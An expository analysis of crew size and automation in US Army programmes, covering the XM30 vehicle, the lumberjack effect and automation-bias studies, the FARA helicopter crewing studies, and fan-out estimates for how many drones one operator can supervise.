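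Coffman said the crews had coped but gave no measurements of their workload. One industry source expected two soldiers to be overwhelmed by decisions whatever AI they had. Breaking Defense cited a discouraging precedent from 1940, when many French tanks had a driver and one soldier in the turret, who had to find the enemy, aim and load. Most German tanks divided that work among three men. In the new vehicle, an infantry passenger could help with the sensors, but only until the infantry got out to fight.

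According to *Use of Crew Augmentation Techniques to Reduce Combat Crew Size* (2024), the possible goals of the Army programme behind the modified Bradleys were to let the crew do more than before or to let a smaller crew do at least as well as the original one. The replacement vehicle may have to meet both goals. Its two soldiers may also have to operate the loitering munitions it is due to carry, which are small drones that search for a target and crash into it.

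The vehicle is now called the XM30, and General Dynamics and American Rheinmetall are competing to build it. Shephard Media's *XM30 competitors keep their cards close as US Army decision approaches* (2026) reported that both designs have a crew of two. The Vanguard USA's *XM30 Bradley replacement prototypes reach Army testers* describes side-by-side stations for a commander and a driver, with cameras that show them everything around the vehicle. The commander will presumably do most of the gunnery that the software doesn't, much like the commander in the worked example. The smaller crew has not yet produced a lighter vehicle. Both prototypes weigh about 50 tons, compared with 40 for the Bradley, though they also have a much larger gun.

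The Army has not committed to either design. Feickert and Holcombe's *The U.S. Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* explains that in February 2026 Army leaders declined to sign the decision that would have moved the XM30 into formal development, because they wanted to keep other designs under consideration. Both companies delivered their first prototypes around the end of August, and each is to supply eight. Defense Daily's *GD To Deliver All XM30 Prototypes By Late November* reported that General Dynamics expected soldiers to begin operating its vehicles in late November or December, including in mock battles. Trials at Fort Hood in Texas could last until February or March 2027, and the Army expects to choose a winner by June, though it may choose neither.

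The trials will probably reveal a lot about the crew stations. An American Rheinmetall executive told Military Times that the two designs were likely to be physically similar, and that soldiers' experience of the controls could be one of the differences between them (*The Lynx XM30 is making its case*, 2026). Trials can also overturn staffing plans. When the Army tested robotic combat vehicles in 2024, one unit wanted three control vehicles for every two robots, rather than the two that planners had expected, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024).

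Mock battles may still miss much of what a crew does. *Why Tanks Need 4 Crew Members, Not 3* (Creed, 2018), an Army colonel's case against smaller tank crews, lists work away from the controls. Crews guard their position, watch for aircraft on road marches, carry messages when the radios are silent and walk ahead of the vehicle to guide it through tight places. They replace broken tracks, recover damaged vehicles, and must also eat and sleep. A model of a short engagement leaves all this out. IMPRINT can represent some of it, but only if someone includes those hours in the mission. Analysts used IMPRINT to study crew size and continuous operations for a planned howitzer.

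If each soldier in a crew of two needs six hours of sleep a day and one must always be awake on guard, both can be awake for at most 12 hours in 24. Three soldiers sleeping in turn could keep two awake around the clock, enough to operate a vehicle with two crew stations. So a third soldier might be worth having even if the software works perfectly and a fight never requires a third job. This argument is weaker for the XM30 than for a tank, because the infantry it carries can stand guard and help with repairs when they are nearby. The Fort Hood trials could show how much that help matters if some crews had to look after their vehicles for several days without it.

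## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Two soldiers can operate a vehicle like the XM30 only while its software does a third soldier's work, so the Army needs to know how they would cope if the software stopped. Designers commonly assume that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but leaves people less able to take over when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. If the effect is real, a trade-space analysis that scores each allocation only while the automation is working will overrate the more automated options.

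The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. It pooled the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if the machine does more within a stage of the work, takes over a later stage, or both. This rule can't rank a system that fully automates analysis against one that partly automates the decision, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

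The four researchers ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated. They then ranked the results, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
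|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Other tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Other tasks, after the automation fails | 3 | 0 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages support the trade-off, most strongly for routine performance. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two of the 12 experiments workload clearly rose with automation. Tau measures only how consistent an effect is, not how large. A delay of one second and a delay of one minute could both produce a tau of −1, so an analyst can't use this table to set a failure score in a trade space.

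How much a failure harmed performance seemed to depend on which stage the machine had taken over. Six experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose the action. Across them, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. In air defence, the boundary would fall between software that estimates how likely a track is to be hostile and software that recommends firing. Having a human approve a recommended shot would already be on the riskier side, although it looks cautious.

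However, only two of the six experiments measured performance on the main task after a failure, and Manzey and Onnasch co-wrote both. The −0.90 is therefore much less reliable than it looks, though the boundary is still a good hypothesis for a designer to test.

### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators run nuclear power stations, argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that such results provide little evidence about complex work. Of the other four experiments, two used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots. Only the experiment with controllers contributed a result for performance after a failure, and its tau was 0. These four experiments are also weak evidence against the effect, because one of the military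 experiments had six participants and the other had three for each level of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported their own experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power station. Eight crews followed operating procedures with four degrees of computer support, the lowest of which was manual. In every scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close another valve to compensate. More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the valve. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect would have it fall.

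Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight.
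- The test of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The equipment that failed was a valve, not the software that supported the crew.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusions. They addressed the small sample by adding data from two more scenarios, which gave them a much better chance of detecting an effect. They still found no effect on response time or task performance. The objection about situation awareness is harder to dismiss, and the rise in situation awareness they reported is probably their least reliable result.

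Their argument about the valve is the stronger one, at least for military purposes. They returned to the point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation safety events to challenge narrow definitions of failure. Automation can work as its designers intended and still leave the crew in trouble because something it depends on has gone wrong. An enemy causes this kind of failure by feeding false signals to a radar, and the identification software may show no fault.

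By contrast, another nuclear experiment, in which Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, found that a high level of automation gave good performance and lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues also note that aviation accident reports often cite such problems. Those reports cover experienced crews in real aircraft, but not the flights on which a crew took over smoothly. Wickens and colleagues concede that the strength of the effect in complex work is an open question, which seems right.

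### Why people are slow to take over

The usual explanation is loss of situation awareness, since someone who isn't doing a task has less reason to keep track of it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately.

Evidence from armoured vehicles is less convincing. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* links high automation to lower awareness, partly because participants' eyelids were open 1.365 mm less. But the paper also reports higher awareness when participants received cues through two senses instead of one, even though their eyelids were then open about 2 mm less. A smaller eyelid opening can't indicate both lower and higher awareness, so a crew-station designer shouldn't rely on it.

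A second explanation is complacency, or checking the automation too little. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student worked out whether they would pass too close and, if so, moved one. For the other half, the software itself moved the aircraft. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

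Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed. In that time, an aircraft at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles, a third of the minimum separation. The two groups resolved similar shares of the missed conflicts. The more automated version did not significantly reduce workload, but students using it raised fewer false alarms.

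They also trusted the software more, which is consistent with complacency. But students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust rose above their own average. Each one-point rise in workload above a student's average, on a ten-point scale, cut the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. Overload may therefore be as dangerous as complacency, which would fit the simulated airline pilots who dropped monitoring before other tasks when they had too much to do.

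Griffiths and colleagues' software failed on one conflict in five, and people are likely to watch such a system fairly closely. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and step in effectively. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite a supporting 2016 review, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

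Automation bias is relying too heavily on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. An operator who approves everything makes an error of commission whenever the machine is wrong.

Lost skill is the hardest of these problems to study, because it develops over months or years. An operator who has not identified a track by hand for two years may realise at once that the computer has failed, but still be slow to identify tracks without it. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment had practised the manual task for half an hour just beforehand, so lost skill can't explain their 12-second delay. For the same reason, short experiments like this one probably understate how badly long-serving operators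 would do without their automation.

### Do AI decision aids show the same pattern?

Recent experiments with AI advice mostly test automation bias. They show a large benefit in routine conditions but mixed evidence of harm when the AI is wrong.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working on a reasoning task called RAVEN got 24.6% of the answers right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI advice. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its estimated probabilities still answered correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations written by a language model. The explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy either, so designers should not assume that explanations make an AI easier to check.

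These low recovery rates don't by themselves show strong automation bias, because people working alone got only about a quarter of the answers right. Unless the questions the AI got wrong were unusually easy for people, most participants would have got them wrong anyway. To show that the advice did harm, researchers need to know how unaided people answer the same questions.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) makes that comparison for default judgments, which are rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. It counts a case as over-reliance only if assisted reviewers accepted a wrong AI recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. There were few such cases for each legal requirement. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

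Expertise may explain part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. In the dispute over the meta-analysis, the effect was also clearest among people with little experience of the work.

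Kahn and colleagues provide the most direct military evidence. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft in a survey, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 demographically similar members of the public in nine countries. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated to the quality of its advice. They were less prone to automation bias and to the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

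Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but say they can't prove it. The public took the survey earlier, so the cadets may have had more experience with AI by the time they took theirs. The cadets were also volunteers who typically spent 12 minutes on the survey, with no lives at stake. The Patriot crews criticised for trusting their system too much were also trained soldiers.

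None of these four AI studies tests the full lumberjack effect. They compare people with and without advice, or different kinds of advice, but they don't compare degrees of automation or make people take over after the AI is removed. They are therefore more useful for predicting how operators will handle bad advice when a human must approve decisions than for predicting what a two-person crew will do when its software stops working.

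### What can an analyst assume?

Analysts can reasonably assume that automation improves routine performance while it works as intended. It is less certain to reduce workload, so they should check this for each design. A cautious analyst would also assume that when the automation fails, people will do worse the more it has been choosing actions for them, but no published figure shows how much worse they will do with a new system.

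Each allocation therefore needs two performance scores, *R* for when the automation works and *F* for when it fails. If it fails in a share *q* of cases, average performance is

(1 − *q*)*R* + *qF*

Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a lightly automated system detects 90% of hostile drones when it works and its crew detects 80% when it fails, while the figures for a heavily automated system are 96% and 50%. If both systems have the same probability of failure, *q*, the heavily automated one detects more drones on average as long as *q* is below one in six. But if an enemy can cause the failure, *q* may be close to 1 during an attack, and the lightly automated system would then detect more.

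Because of the automation conundrum, the analyst also can't assume that *F* stays the same when *q* improves. Suppose engineers cut the heavily automated system's failures from 10% of cases to 5%, and its crew, now less watchful, detect only 30% of drones during a failure instead of 50%. Average detection still rises, from 91.4% to 92.7%. A hard limit on *F* would reveal the crew's worse performance during failures, which the average doesn't show.

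Only tests of the particular system can supply *F*. Besides sudden shutdowns, the tests should include wrong advice and false sensor data, which may be harder to notice. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) suggests that a list of failure types could help testers find hazards in operational systems. Testers also need real operators at the workload the allocation would give them, and a comparison group handling the same cases without the automation. To detect lost skill, they would have to test the same crews again after the crews had used the automation for months.

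Surprise is the hardest condition to reproduce in tests, because a crew that has seen one failure will look out for the next. Each crew can therefore provide only one result for an unexpected failure. If testers surprise ten crews and three miss the failure, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Army could start collecting such results at Fort Hood by switching off the XM30's target-spotting software once for each crew, without warning.

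## What did the Army's helicopter crewing studies find?

Researchers studying the Army's planned scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA), had to consider its crew before the aircraft had flown, whereas the Army can test the XM30's crew in a real vehicle. The FARA programme began in 2018 as part of Future Vertical Lift, the Army's plan for a new family of helicopters and similar aircraft. FARA was to succeed the Kiowa, a scout helicopter the Army had already retired.

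Army helicopters normally had two pilots, one to fly and one to do everything else. Sushereba, Militello and colleagues report in *Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft* that the Army wanted the new aircraft to be able to fly with two pilots, one pilot, or possibly none, depending on the mission. If no pilot was aboard, operators on the ground or in another aircraft would manage it.

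The Army had already considered using one pilot in the 1980s, when it hoped that a single pilot could operate a planned light helicopter. Analysts advised using a crew of two until the critical technologies had matured and simulations had confirmed that one pilot could cope.

### Studying work that does not yet exist

Researchers can interview the crews of today's helicopters, but new equipment changes the work. FARA's crew would direct small drones launched from the aircraft and carry out electronic warfare, such as jamming enemy radars. As far as Sushereba and colleagues knew, nobody in the Army did electronic warfare from a helicopter. In 2000, David Woods and Sidney Dekker called this the envisioned world problem, the question of how a study of present work can guide the design of future work that new technology will transform.

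Woods and Dekker gave four reasons for caution about any description of future work. Many different futures are possible, and each description leaves out most of the detail. The ideas can easily become disconnected from research, and their supporters grow too confident that only the predicted effects will follow. For example, someone may say that one pilot will be enough because the computer will do the flying, without considering who will watch the computer.

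Sushereba and colleagues give a real example of technology that designers added without enough attention to the work. Black Hawk helicopters evacuating casualties in Afghanistan received an infrared sensor to help pilots land in dust clouds. But the Army had not certified the sensor for flying the aircraft, so pilots could not use it to land there. It was also mounted low on the landing strut, where a bad landing could break it, and it was so expensive that breaking it counted as an accident of the most serious class. Many pilots chose to fly without it.

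The alternative is to study the work first. Some limits, such as the laws of physics and human abilities, will still apply in the future, and operators can help researchers judge which others will change. Integrated Cognitive Analysis, which Ernst and colleagues set out in the Journal of Aircraft with FARA's attack mission as their case study, has six activities:

1. Represent the future setting.
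2. Identify the cognitive requirements, meaning what people will have to notice, understand and decide.
3. Identify the demands of the future setting.
4. Explore how people and machines will depend on each other.
5. Model and simulate the work.
6. Analyse the trade space.

The first three activities produce design ideas, and the last three test and refine them. *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift* (Ernst, Militello and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier version with five activities, starting with the trade space. Listing the trade space last makes more sense because analysts need to understand the work before they can tell which options are worth scoring.

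The researchers interviewed Army officials and read military doctrine to represent FARA's future setting. They described the battlefield and the aircraft's likely missions, then asked officials and other experts to comment on the descriptions. The missions were attack, reconnaissance, air assault, and support for air assault and for moving troops and supplies.

To study the cognitive requirements, the researchers interviewed a Navy electronic warfare specialist and Black Hawk and Apache pilots who had led air missions, flown attacks or worked with drones. They asked the pilots about difficult incidents and about how the planned technologies and different crew sizes might help or hinder them.

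*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a later report by much of the same team, describes an incident that suggests why such interviews are useful. An Apache pilot was leading two helicopters in support of soldiers moving through a mountain village. The crews had planned an orbit that made full use of the autopilot. When the soldiers headed towards an overhang where an enemy might hide, the pilot realised that the planned orbit would not keep the sensors on it. Instead, he flew a difficult series of turns by hand through a narrow band of airspace. This gave him more work but made it easier for his co-pilot to keep watching the overhang.

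A lone pilot would have had to fly those turns while watching the overhang. A computer could have taken over the flying, but only if the pilot had a quick way to tell it what the new path had to achieve. With nobody aboard, a remote operator or the software would have had to detect that the old orbit was about to fail. A designer who knew only that the autopilot could hold an orbit would probably have missed all three requirements.

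Roth and colleagues list 25 cognitive requirements from four studies of Army aviators, including tracking targets, replanning in flight and supervising automation. They link all of them to "sensemaking", which means combining new information with existing knowledge to understand a situation and predict what will happen next.

For the later activities, Sushereba and colleagues analysed how the crew and the automation would depend on each other, and used IMPRINT to simulate workload in present and future attack missions. Modelling both kinds of mission gives analysts a baseline, as Mitchell and Samms recommend. But one experienced pilot supplied much of the detail for the models, and analysts could not time tasks that no crew had performed. The models are therefore better for finding possible workload peaks than for deciding whether one pilot could cope.

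### Scoring the crews

The team then planned a workshop of several days at which Army officials and other experts would compare the possible crews. Participants would first do activities to immerse themselves in the future missions and help them describe the tasks, then judge each crew against the main criteria. Sushereba and colleagues expected the workshop to produce recommended crews, with the risks of each and the technology it would need. They wrote before the workshop took place, so they report no scores and recommend no crew.

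Listing the technology each crew option needs is a good idea, because a single pilot might be acceptable with software that can fly close to the ground and unacceptable without it. If that software were late, the Army would know from the list which crew sizes it could no longer choose.

The workshop participants' scores could agree simply because they shared the same assumptions. Some of the people likely to attend had already helped define the missions, and some were responsible for the programme. Asking each person to score the crews privately before any discussion would reveal some disagreements, but not a mistake that everyone made.

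NASA faces a similar problem in choosing a crew size for Mars. Its *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) describes a trade space that extends Defense Department methods for deciding how many people a system needs. Because radio messages to Mars can take 22 minutes each way, analysts assigned the crew more of the work that astronauts and ground controllers now share for the International Space Station. They found that a Mars crew would need more than six people to match the working hours of a four-person station mission. NASA has years of station records, whereas FARA's analysts had no comparable record of a helicopter crew directing several drones in a major war. But even the Mars result assumes the tasks would take about as much work as they do on the station.

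### Would the crew be overloaded?

In 2020, the Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory paid for a study of whether crews could fly and fight in FARA without an excessive mental workload. The study also covered a larger troop carrier, the Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft (FLRAA). Ernst, Militello and colleagues (2020), in *Future Vertical Lift Cognitive Workload Risk Mitigation Study*, identified seven new or substantially different sources of demand:

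- directing drones launched from the aircraft;
- flying more nimbly, including in poor visibility;
- exchanging more data to maintain a shared picture of the battle;
- combining data from many sensors, some of them new types;
- surviving more complex threats;
- working at a faster pace;
- supervising automation with several levels of autonomy.

At least three of these come from equipment meant to help the crew, and Ernst and colleagues warned that managing the automation would add to the workload.

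They nevertheless concluded that the Army was on track to deliver both aircraft without overloading crews enough to compromise missions. They expected new tactics and current and planned research programmes to reduce the risk enough, and said it was critical that the Army fully fund the programmes. The conclusion is therefore both a judgement about pilots and a forecast that the research would succeed. It also doesn't settle how many pilots FARA needed, because technology that prevents overload in a crew of two might not do so for a single pilot.

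The Army was paying for a judgement on its own programme from a team that had already spent two years working on Future Vertical Lift. Independent evidence is therefore desirable, although some of the team's advice was probably unwelcome to a buyer hoping that automation would solve the problem. The team advised the Army to develop the whole crew station together, test it often in simulators and in flight, and have a plan for each new technology stating what the people using it would do.

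### Could the aircraft do without a crew?

A MITRE study made the option with no pilots look much weaker. C4ISRNET reported in 2023 that, according to MITRE, by 2030 full autonomy would fail to "faithfully" perform more than three-quarters of the FARA tasks studied. The outlook for 2040 was not much better. MITRE used development documents, academic papers, Army data and interviews with air cavalry to identify at least 10 high-risk and 18 medium-risk obstacles to flying without pilots.

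The main obstacles were immature perception, decision-making and understanding of intent. John Wurts, a MITRE engineer, explained that a scout has to know what the commander wants to learn, what is important enough to report and when to report it. This fits Roth and colleagues' list, in which sensemaking is prominent. Software might detect trucks reliably and still not recognise when their absence is important.

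The forecast doesn't rule out the Army's option with no pilots aboard, because that option included remote operators who could have handled many of the tasks that software could not. A remote crew would depend on a radio link that an enemy might jam, but that weakness is separate from the limits of the software. The share of failed tasks is also a poor measure of how much the aircraft could do, because it doesn't show which failures would ruin a mission or which tasks people could easily do from elsewhere.

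AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026 at interpreting images and carrying out long tasks, so MITRE's forecast is probably too pessimistic about what software will be able to do in 2030. Autonomous flight alone does not show that the forecast was wrong, because flying was not the main obstacle. Roth and colleagues describe earlier trials in which software flew a Black Hawk while its pilot could adjust the route. The software could also scan a landing zone and offer the pilot several places to land. A fair test of the forecast would be a reconnaissance mission in which the software had to decide where to look and what to report.

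Major General Walter Rugen, who led Future Vertical Lift, said MITRE's findings would help decide where to invest. He expected a soldier at the front to remain quicker than the computer until about 2030. Rugen was responsible for developing a crewed scout, so the findings supported his programme.

### One pilot in a simulator

An experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center tested how much a lone pilot could benefit from better flight controls. In *Effects of Control System Augmentation Level on Pilot Workload and Effectiveness*, Berger, Mansur and colleagues (2024) had six pilots with between 1,400 and 5,000 hours of experience fly two scout missions of about ten minutes each in a large moving simulator. The pilots had to stay below 150 feet, look for vehicles and launch drones.

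Two of the four simulated aircraft had full-authority controls, which let the computer move the flight controls through their whole range. It could, for example, hold the aircraft's speed or height for the pilot. The other two had partial-authority controls, like those of older helicopters, which limited the computer's rapid corrections to about 10 to 20% of the range.

| Average per flight | West Virginia, full authority | West Virginia, partial authority | California, full authority | California, partial authority |
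|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds above 150 feet | 4.1 | 7.6 | 28.9 | 57.6 |
| Threat alerts for flying too high | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Pilot's workload rating (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Full authority helped most with precise flying. In the California mission, pilots spent 6.7 seconds outside the required speed range with full authority and 37.2 seconds without it. Full authority helped less with launching drones. Pilots launched a drone for 83% of the target vehicles with full authority and 78% with partial authority. To launch, they had to be above 100 feet, which was only 50 feet below the height limit, and hold their speed within 3 knots. Berger and colleagues chose these launch rules partly to make the pilots work harder.

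Each pilot flew only two of the four aircraft. Three pilots compared full and partial authority in the same type of helicopter. The other three compared a full-authority helicopter that had two main rotors and a pusher propeller with a conventional partial-authority one, so the difference in their results could be partly due to the aircraft. All six flew the full-authority version first. Berger and colleagues point out that practice would have favoured partial authority, which makes the advantage of full authority more convincing.

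The workload results are less clear. Berger and colleagues also recorded the pilots' brain activity and used it to calculate an index that is supposed to rise with mental effort. The index was lower with full authority in West Virginia, which matched the pilots' ratings, but higher in California. Pilots may have concentrated harder in California because the control mode was unfamiliar or because they were flying more precisely. An analyst using only this index would have drawn opposite conclusions about workload from the two missions.

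All the pilots flew alone, so the experiment doesn't show what a second pilot would have added. Both missions were short and in daylight, and the pilots mainly had to launch each drone, not supervise it afterwards. Roth and colleagues recommend testing new cockpit technology in a range of realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones, and using several measures of its effects. To compare crew sizes, testers could have single pilots and two-pilot crews fly the same long mission while directing several drones, then change the mission halfway through, as the soldiers did in the Apache incident.

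### The option outside the trade space

The Army cancelled FARA in February 2024 after spending about $2 billion on it (Whitcomb, 2024, *US Army ends Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft program*, Reuters). In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Aviation Investment Rebalance*, General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, said the war in Ukraine had shown that aerial reconnaissance had fundamentally changed. Sensors and weapons on drones and in space had become more common, cheaper and longer-range. FlightGlobal also named limited budgets as a major factor.

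Defense News' *US Army spent billions on a new helicopter that now will never* (2024) reported that uncrewed aircraft and sensors would take over most armed scouting. Congress's audit office, GAO, warned that the Army might have less capability than planned for crewed reconnaissance and attack. The Army intended to fill the gap with drones and, for attack missions, with its existing helicopters.

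This decision is consistent with MITRE's forecast because the two concern different questions. MITRE asked whether software could do the work of FARA's crew, while the Army decided to carry out most of the mission without requiring any single aircraft to do all of that work. For example, if many cheap drones can watch a valley at once, none of them needs a pilot's judgement about which end to search first, and people elsewhere can interpret the pictures.

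The crewing studies varied the number of pilots but kept the helicopter, so their trade space excluded the solution the Army eventually preferred. This was mostly because they had to answer a question about crewing, and the choice between a helicopter and a fleet of drones belongs in an earlier analysis of alternatives. But a crewing team can still warn its sponsor. If flying without a crew scores nearly as well as flying with one, the team should ask why the aircraft needs a cockpit. Sushereba and colleagues had noted that the picture of the future would change with the Army's priorities and understanding.

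The Army cancelled FARA for reasons other than crewing, so the cancellation is little evidence of whether Integrated Cognitive Analysis works. But it rules out the best test of the method, which would have been to compare its predictions with the experience of FARA crews. The Army kept FLRAA, so it can still check the part of the 2020 workload forecast that covers that aircraft. For a fair check, analysts would have to record before the trials when they expect the crew to be overloaded, and testers would have to look for overload at other times too.

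## How many uncrewed vehicles can one person supervise?

Replacing a scout helicopter with drones, as the Army now plans, reduces personnel only if each person can supervise several drones. Researchers often estimate that number using a measure called fan-out, first applied to ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain that fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person takes to bring it back to that level.

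Suppose a drone searches an area for six minutes and then needs one minute of its operator's attention to start on the next. Every seven minutes, each drone uses one minute of the operator's time, so the operator has time for seven drones. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the drone the operator is dealing with while the other six work alone. If engineers double the neglect time to 12 minutes, fan-out rises to 13. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds has the same effect without changing the drone. A better map display may therefore raise fan-out as much as a much more capable drone would, and it probably costs less.

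Neglect time also depends on how much idle time the commander will accept. If a drone that has finished its area is allowed to circle for three minutes before anyone redirects it, its neglect time is nine minutes and fan-out is ten, but each drone searches less ground per hour. An analyst should therefore treat seven busy drones and ten partly idle ones as separate options in the trade space.

Researchers still use fan-out to estimate the maximum number of drones per person, according to *FleetScape* (2026), but the formula assumes that the vehicles are identical and don't depend on each other, and that the operator can work without a pause. If fan-out is seven, an operator with seven drones is busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Since the busy share is the number of drones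 divided by fan-out, a 70% limit allows 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 drones, which rounds down to four.

### Waiting for attention

Drones don't ask for help at neat intervals. If two need a new area at the same moment, one has to wait, and if the operator hasn't noticed that either needs help, both do. Cummings and Mitchell divide a vehicle's waiting into three kinds:

- Interaction: the operator is working out what is wrong with this vehicle, choosing a solution and sending the command.
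- Queue: the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- Loss of situation awareness: the operator does not realise that the vehicle needs help.

Interaction time already includes the waiting during an interaction. Cummings and Mitchell add the other two kinds to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queue wait + unnoticed wait) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of 15 seconds in a queue and 45 seconds unnoticed, fan-out falls from seven to four (360/120 + 1).

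To measure the waits, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were serving or trainee officers, but none had operated drones in service. Each person did one half-hour session with 7 events that required a change of plan and another with 13. There were four versions of the software, with three people using each:

| Version | What the software did |
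|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table of text |
| Passive | Showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also flagged periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and recommended changes |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds |

Interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds, queue waits 35 seconds and unnoticed waits 263.7 seconds. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. They typically occurred when an operator forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area.

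In data from the harder session, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software version. The 36% drop was for the superactive version, which gives the operator a veto. Automating the weapons shortened the interactions, but operators still failed to notice when an aircraft needed a new plan.

The active version, which was meant to spread out the work, did worse than expected. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods it predicted, and in the harder session they neglected the aircraft that needed help at that moment. Their aircraft spent as long in queues as those of people using the plain table. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that operators using the active version were not effectively controlling even four aircraft.

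These differences are uncertain because each version had only three people. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the measured times do not apply directly to a real mission. The software recorded an unnoticed wait whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, which would include time when the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it. All the waits come from people supervising four aircraft. Queues grow as vehicles are added, so a designer can't use waits measured with four aircraft to justify assigning eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the revised formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

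### What else takes up the operator's time

By 2008, simulator studies had found that one person could control from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. The number can be higher when the vehicles need only occasional high-level instructions. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes an experiment in which people redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether the mission's pace was slow or fast.

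Asking operators how many vehicles they can supervise is easier but less reliable. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people who searched for targets with several drones thought they could manage 7.54 drones with a software adviser and 6.83 without it. These figures measure confidence, and operators who don't notice that drones are waiting have no reason to lower their estimates.

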